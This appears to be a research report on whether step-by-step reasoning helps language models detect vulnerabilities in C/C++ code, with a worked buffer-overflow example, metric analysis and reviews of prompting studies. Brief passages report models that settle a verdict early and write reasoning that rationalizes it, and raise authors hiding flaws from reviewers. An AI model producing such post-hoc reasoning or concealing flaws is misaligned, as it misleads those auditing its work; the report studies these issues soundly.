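# Does step-by-step reasoning help AI models find subtle flaws in code? Evidence from vulnerability detection and what it means for auditing AI-written code

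## Code flaws, AI reviewers and written reasoning

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make a program do something it should not, such as reveal private data or run the attacker's commands. Programmers look for these flaws by reading code, running it on strange inputs, and using static analysis, which checks code against rules without running it. In recent years they have also begun asking large language models whether code is vulnerable. Many of these models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but it isn't obvious that this makes them better at finding vulnerabilities. The question matters more as models write a growing share of the code that needs checking.

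The *author* is the person or model that wrote the code, and the *reviewer* is the model that examines it for flaws. This report is about the reviewer's reasoning, not any reasoning an author model may have done while writing the code.

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of types of software weakness. Version 5.0, released in October 2026, lists 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). Each has a number, such as CWE-416 for the use of memory after the program has freed it. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a weakness as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a flaw that results from a weakness and that someone can exploit, harming the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. Code can therefore match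 the pattern of a weakness and still be safe, which makes reviewing it harder.

### A 64-byte buffer

A small function in C shows most of what makes the job hard. It copies `n` bytes into a buffer, a fixed block of memory, that has room for 64:

```c
void store_name(const char *src, size_t n)
{
    char buf[64];
    memcpy(buf, src, n);
    save(buf, n);
}
```

The call to `memcpy` copies `n` bytes without checking that they fit in the buffer. If `n` is 200, the first 64 bytes fill the buffer and the other 136 overwrite the memory next to it. On most machines that memory includes the address the program returns to when the function finishes, so someone who chooses those 136 bytes may be able to control what the program does next. MITRE's *CWE-120*, the catalogue entry for copying without checking the size of the input, lists crashes and the execution of unauthorized code among the consequences.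 Compilers can add guards that detect some overwrites, but these usually respond by shutting the program down, which may still give an attacker the crash they wanted.

This mistake is decades old and still common. It is a type of out-of-bounds write, which ranks fifth in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), down from second the year before.

The patched version adds one check:

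```c
void store_name(const char *src, size_t n)
{
    char buf[64];
    if (n > sizeof(buf))
        return;
    memcpy(buf, src, n);
    save(buf, n);
}
```

The dangerous line is the same in both versions, and real patches often leave it unchanged too. Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues (2026), in *SBVUL*, marked the exploitable statements in 200 vulnerable functions from real C and C++ projects. In 56% of the functions, the fix left all of those statements unchanged. Fifty-eight of the fixes only inserted code, typically a check before the dangerous statement. A reviewer that always flags `memcpy`, or always ignores it, will therefore give both versions of `store_name` the same verdict. This is why researchers like to test reviewers on vulnerable–patched pairs, meaning a function before and after its fix.

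Such a flaw is subtle because it has no obvious signs. The unpatched function compiles, passes its tests as long as they store short names like "Alice", and looks like thousands of other functions that copy data. To find the error, a reader has to ask how large `n` can get and follow that value to the copy.

A flaw can be subtler than a missing check. Suppose the function then writes a zero byte, the usual end marker of a C string, at `buf[n]`. The check `n > sizeof(buf)` is now wrong because it allows `n = 64`, which puts the zero one byte past the end of the buffer. The correct check, `n >= sizeof(buf)`, differs by one character.

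### Chain of thought, by prompt and by training

A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer. The term comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which gave models eight worked examples to imitate, with the steps written out. On GSM8K, a benchmark of maths word problems, this more than doubled the scores of the largest models tested. On problems that need only one step, it helped very little or lowered scores. It also didn't help small models, which wrote fluent but illogical steps.

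In one of their control experiments, the model wrote a row of dots before its answer instead of reasoning. In another, it gave its answer first and its reasoning afterwards. In both, the model did about as well as it did with no reasoning at all. So at least on those problems, the benefit came from the content of the steps and from their coming before the answer.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues then showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) that the worked examples were optional. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, let the model write out its reasoning, and used a second prompt to extract the answer. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on one arithmetic benchmark and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, but did not improve on commonsense questions.

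These results are for 2022 models, and prompting is no longer the main way to get a chain of thought. A *reasoning model* produces a long one by default because its developers trained it to. *VulnLLM-R* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to train one. Developers can fine-tune a model to imitate reasoning text that another reasoning model generated. Or they can use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and earns a reward when its final answer is right. It learns to reason at length because doing so earns more reward.

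Many reasoning models have a *reasoning effort* setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers, from none to some maximum. Vendors choose their own names for the levels. Pinzger and colleagues, for example, ran Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at a level called "xhigh". The setting is useful for research because it lets an experimenter vary the amount of reasoning while keeping the underlying model the same. Comparing an old ordinary model with a new reasoning model doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two differ in many other ways.

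### Why reasoning might help

Finding a vulnerability takes several steps, even for a person. Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *To Err is Machine*, describe three steps and illustrate them with a real buffer error. The reviewer first has to locate the relevant statements, here the line that allocates a buffer and a later line that uses the length of the string in it to compute a position. The reviewer then has to understand that the buffer may be empty, depending on what the user typed, which makes the length 0. Finally, the reviewer has to connect these facts to see that with a length of 0, the program accesses position −1, which is outside the buffer. The patched version checks the length before the access, so the same three steps should lead to the conclusion that the code doesn't have this flaw.

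A model that answers at once has to do all of this without writing anything down. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, explained early on why that is hard. A language model does a fixed amount of computation before it produces its next word, however difficult the problem. Written steps give it more computation, and they also give it somewhere to keep intermediate values. Nye and colleagues trained a model to predict what short synthetic programs would return, and to do so by listing each executed line along with the values of the variables after it. Accuracy rose from 20% to 41.5%. (With very little training data, on programs that people had written, the same technique did worse than answering directly.)

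The effect is much larger in current models. In *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) gave models 400 cases built from Python and C++ programs and asked them to predict, without running the code, what each program would print or what values its variables would hold at a marked point. For three of the models, high reasoning raised accuracy by 33.1 to 55.2 percentage points compared with reasoning off. The difference was starkest for values in the middle of a loop, where GPT-5.6 Sol got 65.5% right with high reasoning and 7.8% without, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro got 52.8% with it and 0.2% without.

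The "off" setting differed slightly between models (for GPT-5.6 Sol it was the provider's minimal level), but that could hardly account for a gap this large. The models were not reliable even with reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of them, correctly predicted the final output in 93.0% of cases on inputs that produced short runs and 77.0% on inputs that produced longer ones.

This is probably the best reason to expect reasoning to help a reviewer, but predicting execution is easier in one important way, because Chen and colleagues gave the model the input. A reviewer doesn't know in advance that `n` will be 200, for example, so it has to think of an input that breaks the program or convince itself that none exists.

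A second argument for step-by-step reasoning is that a model that has to answer immediately may fall back on surface cues. In *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment*, a survey of how models fail at this work, Ding, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe words like `malloc` and `memcpy` as triggers that nudge a model towards reporting a familiar vulnerability even when the code is safe. Nie and colleagues argue that reasoning about a program's states discourages this pattern matching and carries over better to unfamiliar languages and weaknesses. Ding and colleagues are less hopeful, and think chain of thought narrows the gap between models and human experts without closing it.

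### Why it might not

Reasoning cannot supply a fact that the reviewer does not have. For example, whether the unpatched version of `store_name` is exploitable depends on its callers. If every caller limits `n` to 64, an attacker cannot exploit it. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) examined 151 vulnerable functions from widely used test datasets, and every one required information from outside the function to establish that it was vulnerable. In 40% to 47% of cases, the missing information concerned the function's arguments, as with `n`. A model that sees only the function may still have to guess, however long it reasons. But *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) reports that naively adding context does not effectively fix the problem.

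Guesses of this kind can look convincing. Ding and colleagues describe how the cURL project, which maintains a widely used data transfer tool, paid outsiders to report vulnerabilities. By mid-2025, about 20% of the reports were low-quality AI output and only around 5% were valid. In January 2026, the project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, announced the end of the programme.

A reviewer can also lack the knowledge it needs. A program is vulnerable only relative to some policy about who may do what, and programmers seldom write that policy down. For example, code with missing authorization, fourth in MITRE's 2025 ranking, contains no odd-looking operation, so the reviewer has to know that a check belongs there. Nie and colleagues suspect that general-purpose models have not learned enough about security principles, however well they write code. Older models lacked more basic knowledge. Of the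 300 responses from 2024-era models that Steenhoek and colleagues read, 159 explained a check on a buffer's bounds or for a null pointer, and 80 of those explanations were wrong. If a reviewer misreads the `if` in the patched `store_name`, further reasoning from that misreading will not correct it.

The last worry is that the model settles on a verdict early and spends the rest of its chain of thought justifying it. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted a small reasoning model after each sentence of its reasoning and made it answer. Its answer changed in only 32% of queries, and after the final change it wrote an average of 760 more tokens (word fragments). In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models choosing whether to call a software tool. In some cases they could predict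 the choice from the model's internal signals before it had written any reasoning. When they altered those signals and the choice flipped, the written reasoning often rationalized the new choice.

If reviewers behave like that, their reasoning resembles Wei and colleagues' second control, in which the answer came first and the steps added nothing. But the evidence is mixed. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) used a similar cut-off test on small models solving maths problems. The correct answer was available after the first step in fewer than 5% of the problems that the model eventually solved. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) offers a plausible explanation for the difference. In the two large models it studied, the reasoning was often for show on easy questions that mostly test recall, and more genuine on hard questions that take several steps.

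None of these four studies tested code review, which combines both kinds of question. Tracing `n` to the copy is a multi-step problem, but the verdict is yes or no, so a model can guess it at the outset without tracing `n`, and seeing `memcpy` is enough to prompt a guess. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) warns of the reverse problem, in which a model may identify a vulnerability step by step and then conclude that the code is safe.

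### Two questions

Only experiments can settle whether reasoning improves detection, not arguments like these. The same reviewer must examine the same code with more reasoning and with less, and researchers must count its false alarms as well as the flaws it finds.

It is unclear whether any gain carries over to auditing AI-written code. Most of the experiments use accidental flaws, mainly in human-written code, that somebody later found and fixed. A model may make different mistakes. An author, human or model, might also try to hide a flaw, which would make the reviewer's task harder than spotting a forgotten check on `n`.

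## How detection is measured, and why scores mislead

To compare a reviewer that reasons more with one that reasons less, we need to score how well each finds flaws. Several common scores go up when a reviewer simply flags more code, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better detection.

For each function, the reviewer answers "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable", and researchers compare the answer with a label. *Recall* is the share of vulnerable functions that the reviewer flags. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of safe functions that it flags. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are right, and *accuracy* is the share of all its verdicts that are right. Many papers combine precision and recall into a single number, F1:

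F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a test set holds 100 functions like the unpatched `store_name` and their 100 patched versions, and a reviewer flags every function that contains `memcpy`. It flags all 200, so it doesn't distinguish any vulnerable function from its patched version. Yet its recall is 1, its precision is 0.5, and its F1 is 0.67, which is higher than many real models get.

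Some test sets would inflate the `memcpy` reviewer's score even more. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) used only vulnerable functions, so no flag could be wrong, and any reviewer that flagged something, including the `memcpy` one, would have had a precision of 1.0.

### Scoring pairs

A paired test is much harder to fool. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, introduced this kind of scoring along with PrimeVul, a dataset of 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 benign C and C++ functions. They matched vulnerable functions with their fixed versions and kept the pairs that shared at least 80% of their text, 5,480 in all. The reviewer judges each function separately, and the two verdicts together give one of four outcomes:

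| Outcome | Unpatched `store_name` | Patched `store_name` |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | flagged | cleared |
| Both flagged | flagged | flagged |
| Both cleared | cleared | cleared |
| Reversed | cleared | flagged |

*Pair-correct* is the share of pairs in which the reviewer judges both functions correctly. The `memcpy` reviewer flags both functions every time, so it scores 0. A reviewer that never flags anything also scores 0.

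Pair-correct still needs a baseline, because guessing gets some pairs right. A reviewer that ignores the code and flags each function with a fixed probability *p* gets a pair right when it flags the vulnerable function (probability *p*) and clears the patched one (probability 1 − *p*), so its pair-correct is *p*(1 − *p*). It is equally likely to reverse the pair, clearing the vulnerable function and flagging the patched one. It flags both with probability *p*² and clears both with probability (1 − *p*)².

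Half of the functions in a paired test are vulnerable, so this reviewer's precision is 0.5 and its recall is *p*. Its F1 is therefore 2*p*/(1 + 2*p*).

| Flag rate *p* | F1 | Correct | Reversed | Both flagged | Both cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

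F1 keeps rising with the flag rate, although this reviewer never looks at the code. Pair-correct peaks at 0.25, when the flag rate is 0.5. Only the difference between correct and reversed pairs stays constant, at zero for every flag rate. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, call this difference the *net score*.

The net score also equals recall minus the false-alarm rate. A reviewer flags the vulnerable function in the correct and both-flagged pairs, and the patched function in the reversed and both-flagged pairs, so the both-flagged pairs cancel in the subtraction. Accuracy on a paired test is therefore 0.5 plus half the net score. This makes accuracy a fairer measure than F1 here, as long as the test has equal numbers of vulnerable and patched functions.

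GPT-4 with a chain-of-thought prompt did slightly better than random guessing on PrimeVul's pairs, although Ding, Fu and colleagues judged it no better. It got 12.9% of pairs right, compared with 22.7% for guessing, but it reversed only 8.3%, compared with 24.7%. Subtracting reversed pairs from correct ones gives GPT-4 a net score of about 0.05 and guessing a net score of about −0.02. GPT-4 gave both functions the same verdict in the other 79% of pairs.

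### Sixty-eight models on the same test

Cichoń and Dmitruk set out to measure how much of a reported score comes from the model and how much from the way researchers test it. They ran seven models through APIs on five public benchmarks of function pairs, including PrimeVul, and on 5,705 pairs they had pooled from several sources. They also ran 61 open models of 1.5 to 36 billion parameters on a 1,000-pair sample of the pooled set. Every model got the same prompt and judged each function three times, and the majority verdict counted.

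Across the 42 combinations of API model and benchmark, pair-correct ranged from 0.06 to 0.25 and F1 from 0.36 to 0.68. F1 correlated strongly with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both functions (rank correlation +0.86), but only weakly with pair-correct (+0.16, with an uncertainty interval that included zero). A model's F1 therefore mostly reflected how often it flagged code, and was very little help in judging whether it could tell a flaw from its fix.

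These are the results for the seven API models on the pooled sample:

| Model | F1 | Both flagged | Correct | Reversed | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
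| Qwen3-Coder | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 because it flags nearly everything, but Qwen3-Coder, which has the lowest, gets almost as many pairs right. The pair-correct score can mislead too. The small Qwen3-8B beats Opus 4.8 on it but also reverses about six times as many pairs, which suggests that more of its correct pairs are due to luck. Opus 4.8 has the higher net score.

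For 37 of the 68 models, the 95% interval of the net score includes zero, so this measure can't distinguish them from a reviewer that ignores the code and flags functions at a fixed rate. All 37 are open models. Yet 64 of the 68 gave both functions of a pair the same verdict more often than independent guesses would. They seem to respond to code the two versions share, such as a call to `memcpy`, and much less to the patch.

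Other testing choices mattered less. When a second model, rather than a simple text search, extracted the verdict from each answer, the median change in pair-correct was 0.001. Raising GPT-5.2's output limit from 1,024 to 32,768 tokens raised its pair-correct by 0.02, which is within the noise on the 90 pairs tested. A tight limit can still spoil a test of reasoning because the model may run out of tokens before it answers. At 1,024 tokens, GPT-5.2 gave no verdict in 19% of samples.

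The ranking of models is uncertain for several reasons. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested only one prompt and only C and C++ code, and they attribute differences of 0.03 on a benchmark of 200 pairs to noise. Most of the benchmarks were public before the models came out, so some models may have trained on the answers. The models are also no longer the newest, since Opus 4.8 is older than the Opus 5.5 that Pinzger and colleagues ran. These limitations don't change the problem with F1, because its dependence on the flag rate follows from its formula.

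### What this can tell us about reasoning

The experiment's appendices contain some evidence about reasoning, although the experiment was not a test of it. The prompt required models to put the verdict on the first line and justify it afterwards. Reasoning models could think before writing that line, but the others had to answer immediately, much as in Wei and colleagues' control experiment, where the answer came before the reasoning steps.

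Fifteen of the 61 open models had a net score above 0.05, and 14 of those reasoned before answering. But 11 of the 15 belong to one model family, Qwen, so something about Qwen's training other than reasoning could explain the result.

It is more informative to compare models from the same family. Three families in the data include both an ordinary version and one that usually wrote out its reasoning first:

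| Family | Version | Flag rate | F1 | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | ordinary | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Phi-4-mini | reasoning | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | ordinary | 0.46 | 0.47 | −0.02 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | reasoning | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Olmo-3-7B | ordinary | 0.76 | 0.60 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3-7B | reasoning | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.05 |

Reporting only F1 would overstate how much reasoning helped Phi-4-mini. Its F1 rose from 0.48 to 0.66, but nearly all of that gain comes from flagging twice as many functions. Its net score changed by 0.02, which could easily be noise. Only Olmo's net score gain of about 0.06 looks clearly larger than the noise.

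Even these gains may not come from the reasoning itself, since the two versions in each family also differ in their training. The models are also small, and Cichoń and Dmitruk do not report the reasoning settings for the seven API models, so the results for stronger models can't show whether reasoning helps. The data are consistent with a small benefit from reasoning, and they show how easily F1 could exaggerate it.

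### A signal that the verdict misses

A model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes code, might also contain information about a vulnerability that its verdict doesn't reflect. Researchers test for this by training a *probe*, a small classifier that takes the activations as input. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained probes on labelled pairs and tested them on pairs from other projects. They counted how often a probe scored the vulnerable function higher than its patched version, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing.

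On six open models, the probes ranked 81% to 82% of the pairs correctly. The models' written verdicts ranked 50% to 57% correctly, with ties counted as coin flips. Comparing the probabilities that a model assigned to "yes" and "no" did no better, at 45% to 55%.

However, the probes could use length as a cue, since patches tend to add code and the patched function was longer in 87.5% of the pairs. A rule that always called the shorter function vulnerable beat every probe. On 564 pairs of nearly equal length, where this cue was little help, the median probe across 67 models still got 78%, compared with 64% for a baseline that used only which words and symbols appeared in the code. But the median probe fell to 55% on the 125 pairs in which the patch had removed code, so the probes had mostly learned to recognize what an added fix looks like.

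Ranking two versions is also easier than judging one. In real use, a reviewer sees only `store_name`, with no patched copy to compare it with. Melo, Catarino and colleagues measured both tasks on eight code models in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (2026). Within pairs, the vulnerable function lay further along a "vulnerable" direction in the activations 87% to 88% of the time. On single functions, their best probe had an AUROC of 0.648. AUROC measures how well scores separate two groups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores of vulnerable and safe functions overlapped so much that no cut-off could separate them well.

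Two other studies found a similar gap between activations and verdicts, though neither found a very good detector:

- Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, tested five models on Python vulnerabilities of types that the probe had not seen in training. The written verdict was the same for both functions in 72% to 97% of cases, and chain-of-thought prompting didn't fix this. The probe ranked 61% to 67% of the pairs correctly, but its lead over the best prompting method was narrow and not always statistically significant.
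- Lbath and Amini (2026), in *REVA*, trained a more elaborate probe on PrimeVul and made it judge functions one at a time. With the best of three models it reached 60.0% accuracy and a false-alarm rate of 40%, which is a net score of 0.20. Across the three models, a direct yes-or-no answer to the same prompt was 7 to 9 points less accurate. VulTriage, a detector that reasons over several model calls, got 59.2% with that same model and took over 250 times as long.

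The probe results make it unlikely that the low scores are due entirely to a lack of clues in the code. But they don't show that a model detects a flaw and fails to report it, because a probe learns from labels and can pick out a pattern the model never uses. To test whether the model uses the pattern, researchers would have to alter the activations and see whether the verdict changed, which Cichoń and Dmitruk did not do. Written reasoning may help a model turn such a signal into a verdict, but none of these experiments tested that directly.

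### When the label is wrong

Every score so far depends on correct labels, but many of the labels are wrong. Most datasets start from a commit, a saved set of code changes, that fixed a vulnerability. They label every function that the commit changed as vulnerable before the fix and safe after it. But a fix often changes functions that weren't vulnerable. If a programmer fixed `store_name` by giving it a new parameter, every function that calls it would have to change too, and the old versions of those functions would be labeled vulnerable. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, such changes accounted for 38% to 66% of the wrong labels, depending on the dataset.

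*VulValidate* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes a case from the compression library zstd. One commit changed four functions, and the widely used dataset BigVul labels all four as vulnerable. When an AI agent rebuilt the old code and attacked it, one function wrote a byte past the end of a buffer. In the other three, the commit had only added debugging messages.

Zhang and Chen ran the agent on all 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable in three datasets. It confirmed a defect in 92% of those in PrimeVul, 56% in DiverseVul and 40% in BigVul. The agent could not reach a decision on many of the rest, including about a third of those in DiverseVul, so the unconfirmed labels are not all mistakes. "Confirmed" means only that the agent triggered a real defect in the function. The defect may not be the one the commit was meant to fix, the fix may not remove it, and an attacker may not be able to reach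 it. If the fix doesn't remove it, the "patched" function is still vulnerable, and a reviewer that flags both versions is right but is marked wrong on the pair.

Wrong labels can make a detector look far better than it is. LineVul, an older detector trained on data with such labels, had a precision of 0.91 on BigVul's original labels but only 0.47 on the corrected ones. Repeated code can also inflate scores, because a detector may be tested on functions it saw in training. Ding, Fu and colleagues found that 12.7% of BigVul's vulnerable test functions were exact copies of training examples. A model that reached an F1 of 68% on BigVul got 3% on PrimeVul, which has no such copies and fewer wrong labels.

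Wrong labels can also give a good reviewer a low score. Ding, Fu and colleagues checked 50 vulnerable functions from each of several datasets by hand and found that only 36% of the labels in VulnPatchPairs were correct. A perfect reviewer would find no vulnerability in either function in most of the other pairs, so its pair-correct score would be only about 0.36. In PrimeVul, 86% to 92% of the labels were correct, depending on the labelling method. The seven API models still had pair-correct scores of 0.07 to 0.18 there, so wrong labels can't be the main reason for their low scores.

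### When the answer depends on the caller

Even a careful human may be unable to tell whether a function is vulnerable without seeing the rest of the program. This was true of all the vulnerable functions in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, and 82 of 90 functions labelled secure could be vulnerable if another program called them in the wrong way. One of the vulnerable functions, from the machine-learning library TensorFlow, divides by a number that its caller supplies. It crashes if that number is zero, and nothing in the function shows whether it ever can be.

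*Graph Is the Verifier* (2026) gives a lower figure. It used Opus 4.8 to judge 138 vulnerable functions and found that 72% needed evidence from elsewhere in the program. The model was given a summary of each defect, which may have made some flaws look more obvious than they would to a reviewer without one. Either way, a test that shows one function at a time often leaves out the evidence needed to decide whether that function is vulnerable.

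Pairs only partly help with this. A reviewer that assumes the worst about callers will flag the unpatched `store_name`, and it can clear the patched version because of the new check. A reviewer that assumes callers always pass a sensible `n` will clear both, so it gets the pair wrong even though its assumption is reasonable. An even more suspicious reviewer might also flag the patched version, because `src` could point to fewer than `n` bytes and `memcpy` would then read past the end. The test counts that flag as a false alarm, even though the weakness is real if any caller allows it.

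Some researchers have responded by asking models for more than a yes-or-no answer. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) has the model report potential vulnerabilities together with the conditions under which they would be real. It measures reviewing effort as the average number of findings someone has to examine before confirming one known vulnerability. Other researchers supply the missing context. In *AEGIS*, Fang, Ding and colleagues (2026) traced data through the whole project and got 122 of PrimeVul's 435 test pairs right, or 28%, compared with 96 for the strongest earlier system they tested. Scoring the explanation as well as the verdict can also show whether the model identified the real flaw.

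### Most code is not vulnerable

In a paired test, half of the functions are vulnerable. In a real project, very few are, and this changes what a flag is worth. The *base rate* is the share of the code under review that is vulnerable. Write *r* for recall, *f* for the false-alarm rate and *b* for the base rate. Then:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

Precision is the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable. Its numerator is the share of all functions that are both vulnerable and flagged, and its denominator adds the share that are safe but flagged by mistake.

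Suppose a reviewer has a recall of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.5, which is within the range of 47% to 81% for the strongest earlier systems that Fang and colleagues list for PrimeVul. Suppose also that 3% of functions are vulnerable, as in PrimeVul. Out of 10,000 functions, the reviewer would flag 270 of the 300 vulnerable ones and 4,850 of the 9,700 safe ones. Only about 5% of those 5,120 flags would be right. Someone would have to check about 19 flags for each real vulnerability found, and would end up reading half of the code.

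On a balanced test, the same reviewer would have a precision of 0.64 and an F1 of 0.75. At a base rate of 3%, its F1 is 0.10, and the drop comes entirely from the change in base rate. Ordinary code may well have a lower base rate than PrimeVul, because PrimeVul's safe functions come from the same commits as its vulnerable ones. At a base rate of 1%, fewer than 2% of the reviewer's flags would be right.

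Accuracy is useless at these base rates. Zhang and Chen merged their three corrected datasets into one in which 2.96% of the functions are vulnerable. A reviewer that called every function in it safe would be 97% accurate without finding a single vulnerability.

If 3% of functions are vulnerable, a reviewer with a recall of 0.9 would need a false-alarm rate below 2.8% for at least half of its flags to be right. Ding, Fu and colleagues proposed a stricter test, which sets the detector's threshold so that it flags at most 0.5% of safe functions, then measures the share of vulnerabilities it misses. The small models they trained on PrimeVul missed about 90%. Any gain in recall from reasoning has to be weighed against the false alarms that come with it, because raising the false-alarm rate by even a few percentage points can add more false alarms than there are vulnerabilities in the project.

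## Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step

The simplest way to test whether reasoning helps a reviewer is to change the prompt. From 2023 onwards, researchers gave models the same code twice, first with a plain question and then with a request for reasoning. Several studies reported large gains, but most of them measured F1 or accuracy. Some of those gains are much smaller when the net score (recall minus the false-alarm rate) is calculated from the published figures.

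They tried five main kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | What the model receives | What it has to write |
|---|---|---|
| Bare step-by-step | The code, the question and "Let's think step by step" | Free-form reasoning, then a verdict |
| Summarize, then judge | The code with a request to describe it, then the question | A summary, then a verdict |
| Trace the data | The code and an instruction to follow data from its source to any dangerous use | The path of the data and the checks along it, then a verdict |
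| Worked examples | Other functions, each with written reasoning and an answer | Similar reasoning about the new function |
| Self-criticism | Its own first answer | The problems with that answer, then a revised one |

A summary and a data trace of the same code can be very different. A good summary of `store_name` might be "copies a name into a buffer and saves it", which is true of both versions and doesn't mention the missing check. A data trace has to follow `n` from the caller to `memcpy`, so it is more likely to reveal that nothing limits `n`.

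### Describing the code before judging it

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt-Enhanced Software Vulnerability Detection Using ChatGPT*, tested the summarizing prompt on the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT. With the plain prompt, they told the model to act as a vulnerability detection system and asked whether the program was buggy, yes or no. In the two-step version, they first asked the model to describe the code's intent, then asked the same question. On 1,937 C and C++ functions from real projects, accuracy rose from 52% to 74%. On 2,088 Java functions from SARD, a US government collection that includes many synthetic test programs, accuracy fell from 73% to 70%.

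The C and C++ gain came from fewer false alarms. With the plain question, the model called 920 of the 922 safe functions buggy. When it described the code first, it cleared 447 of the safe functions and still flagged 988 of the 1,015 vulnerable ones. On Java, the extra step made the model flag more code, which raised recall from 82% to 93% but also raised the false-alarm rate from 39% to 59%.

The model's improvement on the C and C++ code may have had more to do with asking the question in a second turn than with anything in the summary of what the code was for. When Zhang and colleagues put a summary and the code into a single prompt, accuracy was only 53%. Poor summaries don't explain this, since student raters gave nearly 90% of a sample at least 4 points out of 5.

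The model was also very sensitive to wording. When the plain prompt asked whether the program was "correct" instead of "buggy", the share of C and C++ functions that the model judged faulty fell from nearly 100% to 14%, while accuracy stayed close to 50%. Since changing one word had this effect, a long reasoning prompt could easily change how many functions the model flags too, whether or not the reasoning is good.

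### Worked examples that follow the flaw

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting of Large Language Models for Discovering and Fixing Software Vulnerabilities* (Nong, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses worked examples for five common weaknesses in C and C++. Each example explains the weakness, picks out the statements most likely to contain it, examines the other statements that affect them, and ends with a conclusion about whether the code is vulnerable. For `store_name`, this would mean starting at `memcpy`, looking for anything that limits `n`, and finding nothing.

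They tested GPT-3.5 on 500 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions from real projects, asking whether each function had a particular weakness. F1 was 3.6% with the plain question and 58.5% with the worked examples.

Almost all of this gain came from flagging more functions. Recall rose from 1.9% to 68.7%, while precision fell from 52.9% to 50.9%. In a test with equal numbers of vulnerable and patched functions, those figures imply the false-alarm rate rose from about 2% to about 66%. The net score rose from roughly 0 to 0.02. Flagging functions at random at the same overall rate would have given an F1 of about 57%.

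Nong and colleagues also tried the prompts on 55 recently reported vulnerabilities. GPT-3.5 found 22 of them with the worked examples and 9 with the plain prompt. The list contained only vulnerabilities, so this test couldn't measure how many false alarms would come with the extra finds.

Chain of thought also barely improved GPT-4's net score on PrimeVul's pairs, which was 0.05, compared with 0.03 for a prompt that included two examples instead. The share of pairs it got right more than doubled, from 5.1% to 12.9%, but the share it reversed also rose. For GPT-3.5, correct pairs rose from 5.7% to 6.2% and reversed pairs from 2.7% to 5.5%, so its net score fell. Ding, Fu and colleagues seem generous in calling the progress with chain of thought "slight yet encouraging".

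### Where the reasoning breaks

Renaming a variable shouldn't change a model's verdict if its reasoning follows what the code does. Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023) checked this in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* with SecLLMHolmes, a test framework of 228 pieces of code. They ran eight models with 17 prompts. They asked for a direct answer in six prompts, asked for step-by-step reasoning in another six and supplied a definition of the weakness in the other five. One reasoning prompt followed the way human experts work, which is to get an overview of the code, pick out the risky parts, examine each in detail and then decide.

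Renaming functions or variables, or adding library functions, made PaLM2 and GPT-4 answer wrongly in 17% to 26% of cases. Even changes to whitespace could make step-by-step reasoning go wrong. All eight models answered some questions differently from one run to the next, and all often flagged code that had already been fixed. Ullah and colleagues also found that models focused too much on security-related names and missed actual flaws.

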